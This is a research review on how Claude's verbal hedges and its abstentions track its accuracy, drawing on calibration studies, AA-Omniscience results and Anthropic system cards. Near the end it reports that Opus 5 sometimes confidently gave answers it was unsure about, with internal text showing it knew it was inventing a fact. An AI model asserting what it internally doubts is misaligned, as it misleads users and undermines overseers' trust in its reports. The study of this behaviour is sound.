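Claude usually expresses its confidence to users in words rather than percentages. Suppose Claude writes "probably" in 100 answers and 70 of them are right. The hedge is useful if Claude's other answers are right more often than that. Readers understand it correctly if they take "probably" to mean about 70%. It is faithful if Claude's internal confidence is also about 70%, for example because 14 out of 20 repeated samples agree. Any of these can be true without the others, and researchers have mostly studied them separately. Few of their tests included Claude, and the most detailed ones used models from 2023.

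### Choosing a phrase from a list

Tian and colleagues (2023) also asked Claude 1 and Claude 2 to describe their confidence with a phrase from a fixed list, which ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. The first used the meanings that 123 people had given the phrases in a social media survey. For the second, they split each set of questions into five parts, used four to measure how often Claude was right when it chose each phrase, and applied those rates to the fifth.

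The table also gives the study's second score, for accuracy as the least confident answers drop out. Higher is better.

| | ECE, survey meanings | ECE, Claude's record | Second score, survey meanings | Second score, Claude's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Claude 1, science | 0.253 | 0.089 | 0.664 | 0.623 |
| Claude 1, misconceptions | 0.443 | 0.139 | 0.384 | 0.350 |
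| Claude 2, trivia | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.878 | 0.874 |
| Claude 2, science | 0.238 | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Claude 2, misconceptions | 0.381 | 0.099 | 0.530 | 0.446 |

Both conversions start from the same kind of reply, an answer and a phrase, and differ only in the number they attach to the phrase. The large drops in ECE on science and misconceptions therefore mean that, within a set of questions, the answers given with each phrase were right at a fairly steady rate, but not the rate people expect from the phrase. Claude 2 used "likely" for answers whose chance of being right differed from the word's ordinary meaning, and a reader would need a record of graded answers to find that out. Claude 2 got many of the misconception questions wrong, so its phrases there were almost certainly too strong.

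On trivia, the survey meanings of the phrases worked about as well as meanings based on Claude's record, and slightly better for Claude 1. The survey meanings were therefore roughly right for trivia but badly wrong for another kind of question.

A low ECE after conversion is weak evidence that the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Claude calls half its answers "almost certain", of which 62% are right, and the other half "likely", of which 58% are right. Converting the phrases to 62% and 58% gives an ECE of zero, but the AUROC is only 0.52.

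Claude 2's second score fell when Tian and colleagues used its record, from 0.756 to 0.738 on science and from 0.530 to 0.446 on misconceptions. A new conversion can change this score only by reordering the phrases or giving two of them the same value. Chance may have put some rare phrases in the wrong place in the order, because their success rates came from only a handful of answers.

For Claude 2's science answers, the survey's ranking of the phrases was good enough, and the main error was in the overall scale of the probabilities assigned to them. Rescaling those probabilities with a single fitted temperature, which keeps the phrases in the same order, lowered the ECE from 0.238 to 0.026. The same rescaling helped much less on the misconception questions, where it left an ECE of 0.242.

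### The same phrase on different questions

Claude's record came from the same set of questions as the answers it was used to convert. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested what happens when the questions change. They measured how often seven models, none of them Claude, were right when they used each phrase, on seven sets of questions that included law, medicine and school mathematics.

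These success rates gave an average ECE of 0.08 on new questions from the same set, but 0.18 on a different set, slightly worse than the 0.17 from asking the models for a number. The order of the phrases also changed between sets, with an average correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A phrase's success rate mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on the set, so answers marked "fairly certain" were right more often on easy questions than on hard ones.

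Claude 2's ECE of 0.049 is therefore best read as the calibration someone could achieve with a few hundred graded answers to similar questions. A person who asks Claude about tax law and then cooking doesn't have those graded answers.

### How readers treat an answer with no hedge

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested what people do with a phrase, which a survey of meanings doesn't show. They gave 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

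People relied on 89% of openings that expressed certainty and 10% of openings that expressed doubt. They relied on openings with no marker of confidence, such as "The answer is", almost as often as confident ones, at 86%.

This makes the absence of a hedge as important as its presence. If Claude hedges a few answers accurately and states the rest plainly, readers will probably accept nearly all the rest. Some phrases are also ambiguous. When an expression fell between certainty and doubt, some participants relied on the answer and others didn't, so no single probability describes what readers understood. The participants all lived in the United States. They could also judge only the wording, whereas a real user can often tell whether an answer is plausible.

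### Hedges that nobody asked for

In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also examined how often models hedge. They gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models, including Claude 1, Claude 2 and the smaller Claude Instant 1, using 49 different prompts. About 5% of replies expressed any certainty or doubt when the prompt contained only the question, compared with about 65% when it included a request for the model to express its confidence.

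Across all nine models combined, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. The confident answers were therefore more accurate, but nearly half of them were wrong. For Claude alone, the researchers report only how often it expressed certainty relative to doubt. Claude 2 expressed both about equally often, while Claude Instant 1 expressed doubt more often. Most of the other models expressed certainty more often.

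They suspected that human ratings had taught models to avoid expressing doubt. In four public collections of rated texts, one of them from Anthropic, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. That difference is small, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse in other ways. A test of one open reward model, a program that scores text the way human raters would, provides stronger evidence. The model scored short replies about capital cities that differed in how they expressed confidence. Plain statements averaged 4.0, expressions of certainty 0.8 and expressions of doubt −1.9. Anthropic's own reward models may behave differently.

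More recent work has compared hedges with errors directly, though not in Claude. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt didn't mention confidence, and two people checked the replies for errors and hedges.

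Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. But 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC of the wording was only 0.56. A short formula shows why it was so low. If a model hedges a share *h<sub>w</sub>* of its wrong answers and a share *h<sub>r</sub>* of its right ones, then treating hedged answers as less confident gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+h_w-h_r}{2}$$

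The models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.57, close to the published figure for a three-level scale. Even if they had never hedged a right answer, the AUROC would have been only 0.62, because they didn't hedge about three quarters of their wrong answers.

The missing details made little difference to how often the models hedged. The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and mostly answered the rest as if nothing were missing. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompt's instruction to be concise may have discouraged hedging.

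*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a similar gap in coverage when it sorted answers that Qwen and Llama models gave from their own knowledge by how confident their wording was. Qwen's answers were right 80% of the time with phrases such as "I am confident", 42% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28% with "not sure" or "possibly". But two thirds of its answers had no such phrase, and 59% of those were right. Llama's answers were also less accurate when their wording was less confident, but only 29% of them had no such phrase, so how often a model hedges is a separate skill from how well it chooses its hedges.

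### Comparing hedges with repeated samples

Research on faithful expression sets accuracy aside and compares the wording of a reply with the model's repeated samples.

The method in Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), *MetaFaith*, is typical. A second language model breaks a reply into separate claims and scores how decisive each one sounds, from 0 to 1. The researchers then sample 20 more replies to the same question and count how many support each claim. If dec(*A<sub>n</sub>*) is the decisiveness of claim *A<sub>n</sub>*, conf(*A<sub>n</sub>*) is the support it gets from the samples and *N* is the number of claims, the reply's faithfulness is

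$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932, and I think Smith designed it." The date claim scores 1.0 for decisiveness and the designer claim scores 0.6. Of 20 samples, all support the date and eight support Smith, which gives support rates of 1.0 and 0.4. The gaps between decisiveness and support are 0 and 0.2, so faithfulness, which is 1 minus the average gap, is 0.9 whether or not Smith designed the bridge.

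Most models are confident about most answers, so a model that always sounded sure would get a high average score. To prevent this, the researchers average the scores within each of ten bands of internal confidence and give each band equal weight. Such a model then scores about 0.5 on replies with a single claim.

Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models in the study averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded almost fully certain even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. With whichever of several simple instructions worked best on each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Longer prompts, which described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges, raised some models to about 0.75 on one set of trivia questions. The study didn't test Claude, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote some of the prompts.

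*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models get 0.5 to 0.7 on this score. A model could score higher by sounding exactly 50% sure in every single-claim answer. Its average gap would be 0.25, giving a score of about 0.75, but its wording would reveal nothing about its confidence in a particular answer. The score therefore needs to be paired with a separate measure of whether decisiveness rises with confidence. The score also doesn't show whether a model hedges too much or too little.

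Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small open models to express uncertainty more faithfully. Each model learned to attach a confidence number to every sentence, and training rewarded numbers that matched the agreement among its samples. Good replies got extra weight when the model had also predicted how faithful its numbers would be. Another language model then rewrote the numbers as hedges. On a refined version of the score, two 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.82 and 0.83 when their confidence was expressed in words. With special prompting, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The main comparison did not include Claude.

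A model with a perfect faithfulness score could still state errors without hedging. If it repeats the same misconception in every sample, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with two of its errors in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, faithfulness requires stating that misconception without a hedge. Improving calibration against accuracy can also reduce faithfulness. *MetaFaith* tried three established methods for improving this calibration. Two of them cut faithfulness scores from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 0.1 and 0.3, while the third, temperature scaling, changed the scores by less than 0.1 in either direction.

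The decisiveness score is based on human judgments of wording, so it could misjudge a model that uses "perhaps" consistently but in its own way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) did not rely on how people interpret such phrases. For each phrase, they measured the average agreement among a model's samples for the sentences containing it. They tested 13 models, again not including Claude. If a model used each phrase consistently in its own way, the phrase's average would stay similar from one task to another.

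The phrases' averages carried over only partly. For GPT-5, a phrase's average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same task and by 0.26 on other tasks. Most models' phrases stayed in much the same order across tasks, largely because sentences with no hedge stayed at the top. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between orderings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Models were more consistent in whether they hedged than in which hedge they used.

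The result also depends on how researchers measure internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the wording of open models' written reasoning with three signals of internal confidence. The decisiveness of the wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with agreement among resampled steps. People outside Anthropic can apply only the resampling method to Claude, so a poor result might partly reflect the choice of signal.

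### Too many hedges

Too much hedging can make hedges less useful, because readers spend time checking answers that are right. Suppose Claude answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It hedges 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 540 of the 900 right ones. Hedged answers are wrong 13% of the time and unhedged ones 5% of the time, so Claude does hedge more often when it is wrong. But a reader who checks every hedged answer has to check 620 of them, 540 of which are right, and may eventually stop checking.

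Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared overconfidence with unnecessary hedging in a 50-round game. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer from the AI, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and earned nothing for looking the answer up. They saw their result after each round. When the AI's wording was accurate throughout, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In one version, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and in another it hedged five right answers instead.

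| | Right choices while the wording was faulty | Right choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded sure of wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges did more harm than false certainty at first, but players recovered fully once the wording became accurate. Players who had seen false certainty did not fully recover, and they also started to rely more on hedged answers, although every hedged answer in their version was wrong. Each group had only 25 people. Looking up an answer also took no effort, so the game leaves out the main everyday drawback of needless hedges, which is the effort of checking.

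The clearest evidence of excessive hedging in a model comes from Gani and colleagues, who compared two small models with versions trained on long examples of step-by-step reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the Llama model's reasoning fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence rose slightly on both signals they used. The Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one signal fell much less and the other rose slightly. The trained versions wrote more hesitations and self-corrections without becoming much less confident internally. These scores cover only the reasoning, though, and a model can still give a plain answer after hesitating at length.

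When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for its confidence as a percentage, its answers were somewhat too low, but that doesn't necessarily mean it hedges too much in conversation.

### The missing study of Claude

No published study seems to compare the spontaneous hedges of recent Claude models with their error rates. Two papers from 2026 come close. One of them, *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models questions that had no valid answer and checked whether their wrong replies mentioned the problem. Claude's did so 69.7% of the time, the highest rate, compared with 60.4% for GPT and 42.2% for Phi, the lowest. This is encouraging, but a model that raised problems in every reply would also score well, so how often Claude raises problems when its answers are right matters just as much.

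*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compares how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight other models use words such as "might" and "perhaps", but it relates these rates to the quality of the models' arguments, not to their factual errors. It also notes that a simple word count treats "may" and "could" as doubt even when "may" gives permission or "could" describes an ability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites the linguist George Lakoff's point that hedges can also mark a vague category without expressing doubt about any fact, as in "a tomato is sort of a vegetable".

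A proper test would ask a current Claude model ordinary questions from many subjects, without mentioning confidence or requesting short replies. One group of people would grade each claim with the hedges removed, and another would mark the hedges without knowing which claims were right. The main results would be how often Claude hedged wrong claims and how often it hedged right ones. Researchers should compare these rates within each subject, because a model that hedged all medical answers and no geography answers could look well calibrated just because medicine is harder.

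The graders would also need a rule for replies that ask for more information. Sadi and colleagues found that their raters had marked many such replies as wrong answers, and the researchers had to relabel 247 replies as abstentions.

The study would have to be large, because recent models make few errors on ordinary questions. If Claude gets 5% of its answers wrong, 1,000 answers contain about 50 errors, and the estimated share of errors that Claude hedged could be off by 14 percentage points. With 8,000 answers and about 400 errors, the margin shrinks to about five points.

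Sampling Claude's reply twenty times for some of the questions would show whether its hedges follow its internal confidence. If Claude hedged in only some of its replies to a question, and those replies were wrong more often than the rest, the question's difficulty couldn't explain the difference. Finally, readers would estimate how likely each claim was to be true from Claude's actual sentences, since a phrase may mean something different in a long, fluent reply than it does in a survey.

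## When Claude answers and when it says it does not know

Claude also shows how confident it is by whether it answers a question. If it declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest, it has acted on a good sense of what it knows, even if it never gives a percentage or writes "probably". Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, compare how often recent Claude models answer correctly, answer wrongly and abstain.

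According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company trains Claude "to decline to answer when it is not confident". Anthropic regards factual hallucinations, meaning false statements about the world, as "a knowledge-calibration problem". The statement sets no threshold for how confident Claude should be before it answers.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Anthropic and outside testers both publish results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. Jackson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions from published sources and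 remove ambiguous ones, and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Models must answer from memory, without searching the web.

The prompt requests just the answer and adds that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with each grade, the net score is

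$$100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstentions and partly correct answers score zero. Anthropic reports the same kind of score as a fraction, so its 0.57 corresponds to 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Anthropic sorts replies into three groups, with no grade for partly correct ones.

The grading rules treat some hedged guesses as abstentions. In one example given to the grader, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. If a model added such a disclaimer to every guess, its guesses would not affect its score, whether they were right or wrong.

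### Why the threshold is one half

Suppose a model has a chance *q* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

$$q\times 1+(1-q)\times(-1)=2q-1$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *q* is more than one half.

The threshold depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering pays when

$$q>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to one third. A penalty of nine points would raise the threshold to 90%. Their prompt doesn't state the penalty, although Kalai and colleagues had recommended that tests state it. A model that answers only when it is at least 70% sure follows the instructions, but it loses points by declining questions it has a 60% chance of getting right.

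A test like this checks confidence at a single threshold. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 questions, a 60% chance on 20 and a 30% chance on another 20. Its best policy is to answer the first 80 and decline the rest. On average it gets 69 right and 11 wrong, for a net score of 58. Now suppose the model's confidence in the three groups is 70%, 55% and 10%. It is underconfident in every group, by 25 points on most of the questions, but it makes the same choices and gets the same score. Miscalibration lowers the score only when it puts confidence on the wrong side of 50%. If the model had 55% confidence in the last group, it would answer those questions too, get six right and 14 wrong on average, and score 50.

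A calibration curve requires a confidence level for every answer. When the model decides to answer, researchers learn only that its confidence was above its threshold for answering, and they don't know what that threshold is.

The totals can still show that a model answered too many questions. If fewer than half of its answers are right over thousands of questions, it must have answered many on which it had less than an even chance of being right. In the first results, GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% of the questions right and, based on its published rates, about 49% wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 16% right and about 22% wrong. It declined more questions than almost any other model, but it would have scored higher if it had declined every question.

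Claude Opus 4.1 led that first ranking with a net score of only 4.8, from answering 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but they weren't consistently better at abstaining instead of answering incorrectly.

### What the system cards report

The table tracks this behaviour through 2026, using the Opus 4.8 card and Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos and Fable models with the same number are the same network, but Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards. The net scores are for AA-Omniscience, and the Opus 4.8 score is calculated from the comparison in the Opus 5 card.

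| Model and date of card | Compared with | Right answers | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May | Opus 4.7 | Fewer on at least two of four tests | Fewer on all four tests | About 0.44 |
| Mythos 5, June | Opus 4.8 | More | More on three of four tests | Slightly above 0.57 |
| Opus 5, July | Opus 4.8 | 11 points more | 6 points more | 0.49 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mythos 5 | More | More | 0.57 |

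The cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 use three tests besides AA-Omniscience. 100Q-Hard is Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, SimpleQA Verified is Google's version of SimpleQA, and ECLeKTic covers twelve languages. Each ECLeKTic question comes from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages, so a model often has to recall in one language a fact it learned in another.

Before Opus 4.8, Claude's main weakness was that it guessed too readily. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, an outside review, judged Opus 4.5 better than earlier Claude models on 100Q-Hard but too willing to give wrong answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this stronger model answered 60.1% of 100Q-Hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

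In a comparison of six Claude models, Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of wrong answers on all four tests, which Anthropic attributes mainly to abstention. Opus 4.8's net scores were higher than those of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on every test but about level with those of Opus 4.7. On 100Q-Hard and SimpleQA Verified, Opus 4.8 scored slightly below Opus 4.7 despite making fewer errors, so its number of right answers must have fallen by more than its number of wrong ones. The differences in net score were within the margin of error.

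Mythos 5 improved in a different way, by answering more questions correctly. This put it well above Opus 4.8 on all four tests, even though its share of wrong answers was higher on three of them. Opus 5 moved in the same direction. If the percentages in Anthropic's comparison are shares of all questions, its abstention rate was about 17 points lower than Opus 4.8's, while its share of right answers was 11 points higher and its share of wrong answers six points higher. The net score therefore improved. The totals don't track individual questions, so it is unclear from them how much of the change came from new knowledge and how much from a greater willingness to guess.

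Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, but its extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the two models had about the same knowledge, the additional answers were right about half the time, the rate at which answering and declining give the same expected score. Opus 4.8 was more cautious than Opus 4.7 and likewise lost roughly one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. The net score is therefore a poor guide to changes in caution near this threshold, although a user for whom mistakes are serious would notice them. Separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are more useful.

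One possible reason for the decline in abstention is that newer models recognize more of the people and subjects in the questions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name could suppress the default tendency to decline even when the model didn't know the fact. Another of Anthropic's tests fits this idea. Claude gets a question about the exact command for a software tool absent from its training, and should admit that it doesn't know. Opus 4.8 almost always did so, a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7. A completely unfamiliar tool may be much easier to recognize as unknown than a missing detail about a familiar one.

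Claude may also give some wrong answers even though it doubts them. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic also examined conversations that monitoring systems had flagged as concerning, using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for turning activations into text. In some of these conversations, the text described a fact as invented just as Claude was inventing it. The conversations weren't a random sample and came largely from an early version of the model, so they can't show how common this is.

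### How a leading model can rank 15th

According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the June release, Claude Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, but 15th on the company's measure of how well models avoid wrong answers when they don't know the right one. The index combines tests of several abilities, including coding and science, so a model can lead it despite guessing too often about facts.

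The same contrast can occur within AA-Omniscience because of how Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate:

$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The rate leaves out every question the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Two imaginary models show the effect of this exclusion over 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
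|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed model | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 50% | 11% |
| Cautious model | 30 | 21 | 49 | 9 | 30% | 41% |

The cautious model has the lower hallucination rate even though it gives more than twice as many wrong answers, because it fails to answer far more questions correctly and its wrong answers are a smaller share of those questions. An answer from the well-informed model has an 11% chance of being false, compared with 41% for the cautious model.

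Current results show the same pattern. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It must therefore be wrong on about 12% of the questions, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%.

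The table compares Fable 5.2 with the leader of the original test. The percentages other than accuracy are worked out from the published scores.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

The hallucination rate rose, but the risk of reading a wrong answer fell by more than two thirds. Accuracy probably improved more than it appears to have, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

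A perfectly calibrated model could have a hallucination rate of 57%, so the rate alone doesn't prove overconfidence. If Fable 5.2 were calibrated and had 87% confidence in every answer it gave, it would be right on about 79 of 91 questions and wrong on 12. Declining any of those 91 would have lowered its expected score. But it may instead have answered a few dozen questions out of every thousand with almost no chance of being right, which would produce the same totals.

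Whether Fable 5.2's readiness to answer is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can score at most 64. Given Gemini's hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can be at most about 65%, with wrong answers on about 1.4% of questions. If Gemini is at that limit, Fable 5.2 gives 14 more right answers and 10 to 11 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Fable 5.2 is then the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A doctor checking a dose would probably prefer Gemini's caution, and someone collecting ideas to verify later might prefer Claude's extra answers.

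### The developer's results and the outside ones

Fable and Mythos do better than Opus in both sets of results. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on the July release, describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5 and weaker at recalling facts, which matches the order of the net scores in Anthropic's cards. But both use questions from AA-Omniscience, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated tests would be.

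For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used only the public questions, about a tenth of the original 6,000. With 600 questions, a net score of 0.57 has a 95% margin of error of four to seven points, depending on the number of wrong answers. The eight-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is probably real, especially since both answered the same questions, but gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

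Public questions could also end up in training data. Mythos 5.1's training data extends to June 2026, seven months after Artificial Analysis released the questions. Artificial Analysis checked for widespread memorization by comparing 86 models' scores on the public and private questions of the revised test. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991, and the average was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Widespread memorization would have raised the public scores, though an average over 86 models could hide memorization in a single model.

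Artificial Analysis, the outside tester, isn't completely separate from Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reproduces a post in which Artificial Analysis says it helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before release. Still, Artificial Analysis publishes results for competing developers side by side and keeps most of its questions private, whereas the factual recall results in Anthropic's cards compare Claude only with other Claude models. Anthropic has the advantage of being able to test Mythos without some of the safeguards that affect Fable.

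Those safeguards can make a refusal look like doubt. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5's filters flagged an API request, the API returned a refusal, and testers could either count the task as a failure or send it to Claude Opus 4.8. AA-Omniscience counts a refusal as not attempted, so a blocked biology question would appear as an abstention even if the model knew the answer. Artificial Analysis lists its Fable 5.2 results with "Default Fallback", so another Claude model may have handled some of the questions.

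### Ordinary questions

Neither source measures how often Claude gives wrong answers in everyday use. The test uses questions chosen to be difficult, and the overall error rate depends on how many questions a model can answer. If Claude knew the answer to 98% of what people asked and kept a hallucination rate of 57% on the rest, about 1% of its answers would be wrong. If it knew only 90% and had a hallucination rate of 20%, about 2% would be wrong. The hallucination rate might also change on easier questions, since Claude could find it easier or harder to notice gaps in common knowledge than in specialist knowledge.

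Outside of tests, people seldom tell Claude that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, and they often let it search the web. Many want an explanation of several paragraphs, which requires Claude to decide which details to include rather than simply answer or decline. It can leave out a doubtful date without mentioning the omission, and a test with one-line answers can't record this form of abstention.

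Questions can also contain false premises. To test how Claude handles them, Anthropic asks about things that don't exist, both directly ("Does X exist?") and in a form that takes X for granted ("How is X usually applied?"). Claude gets credit only if it rejects the false premise both times. Opus 4.8 scored highest and Mythos 5 came second, although Mythos 5 knew more facts. If Claude rejects a premise when asked directly but accepts it when the user assumes it, Anthropic considers this dishonest, because Claude is going along with something it knows to be false.
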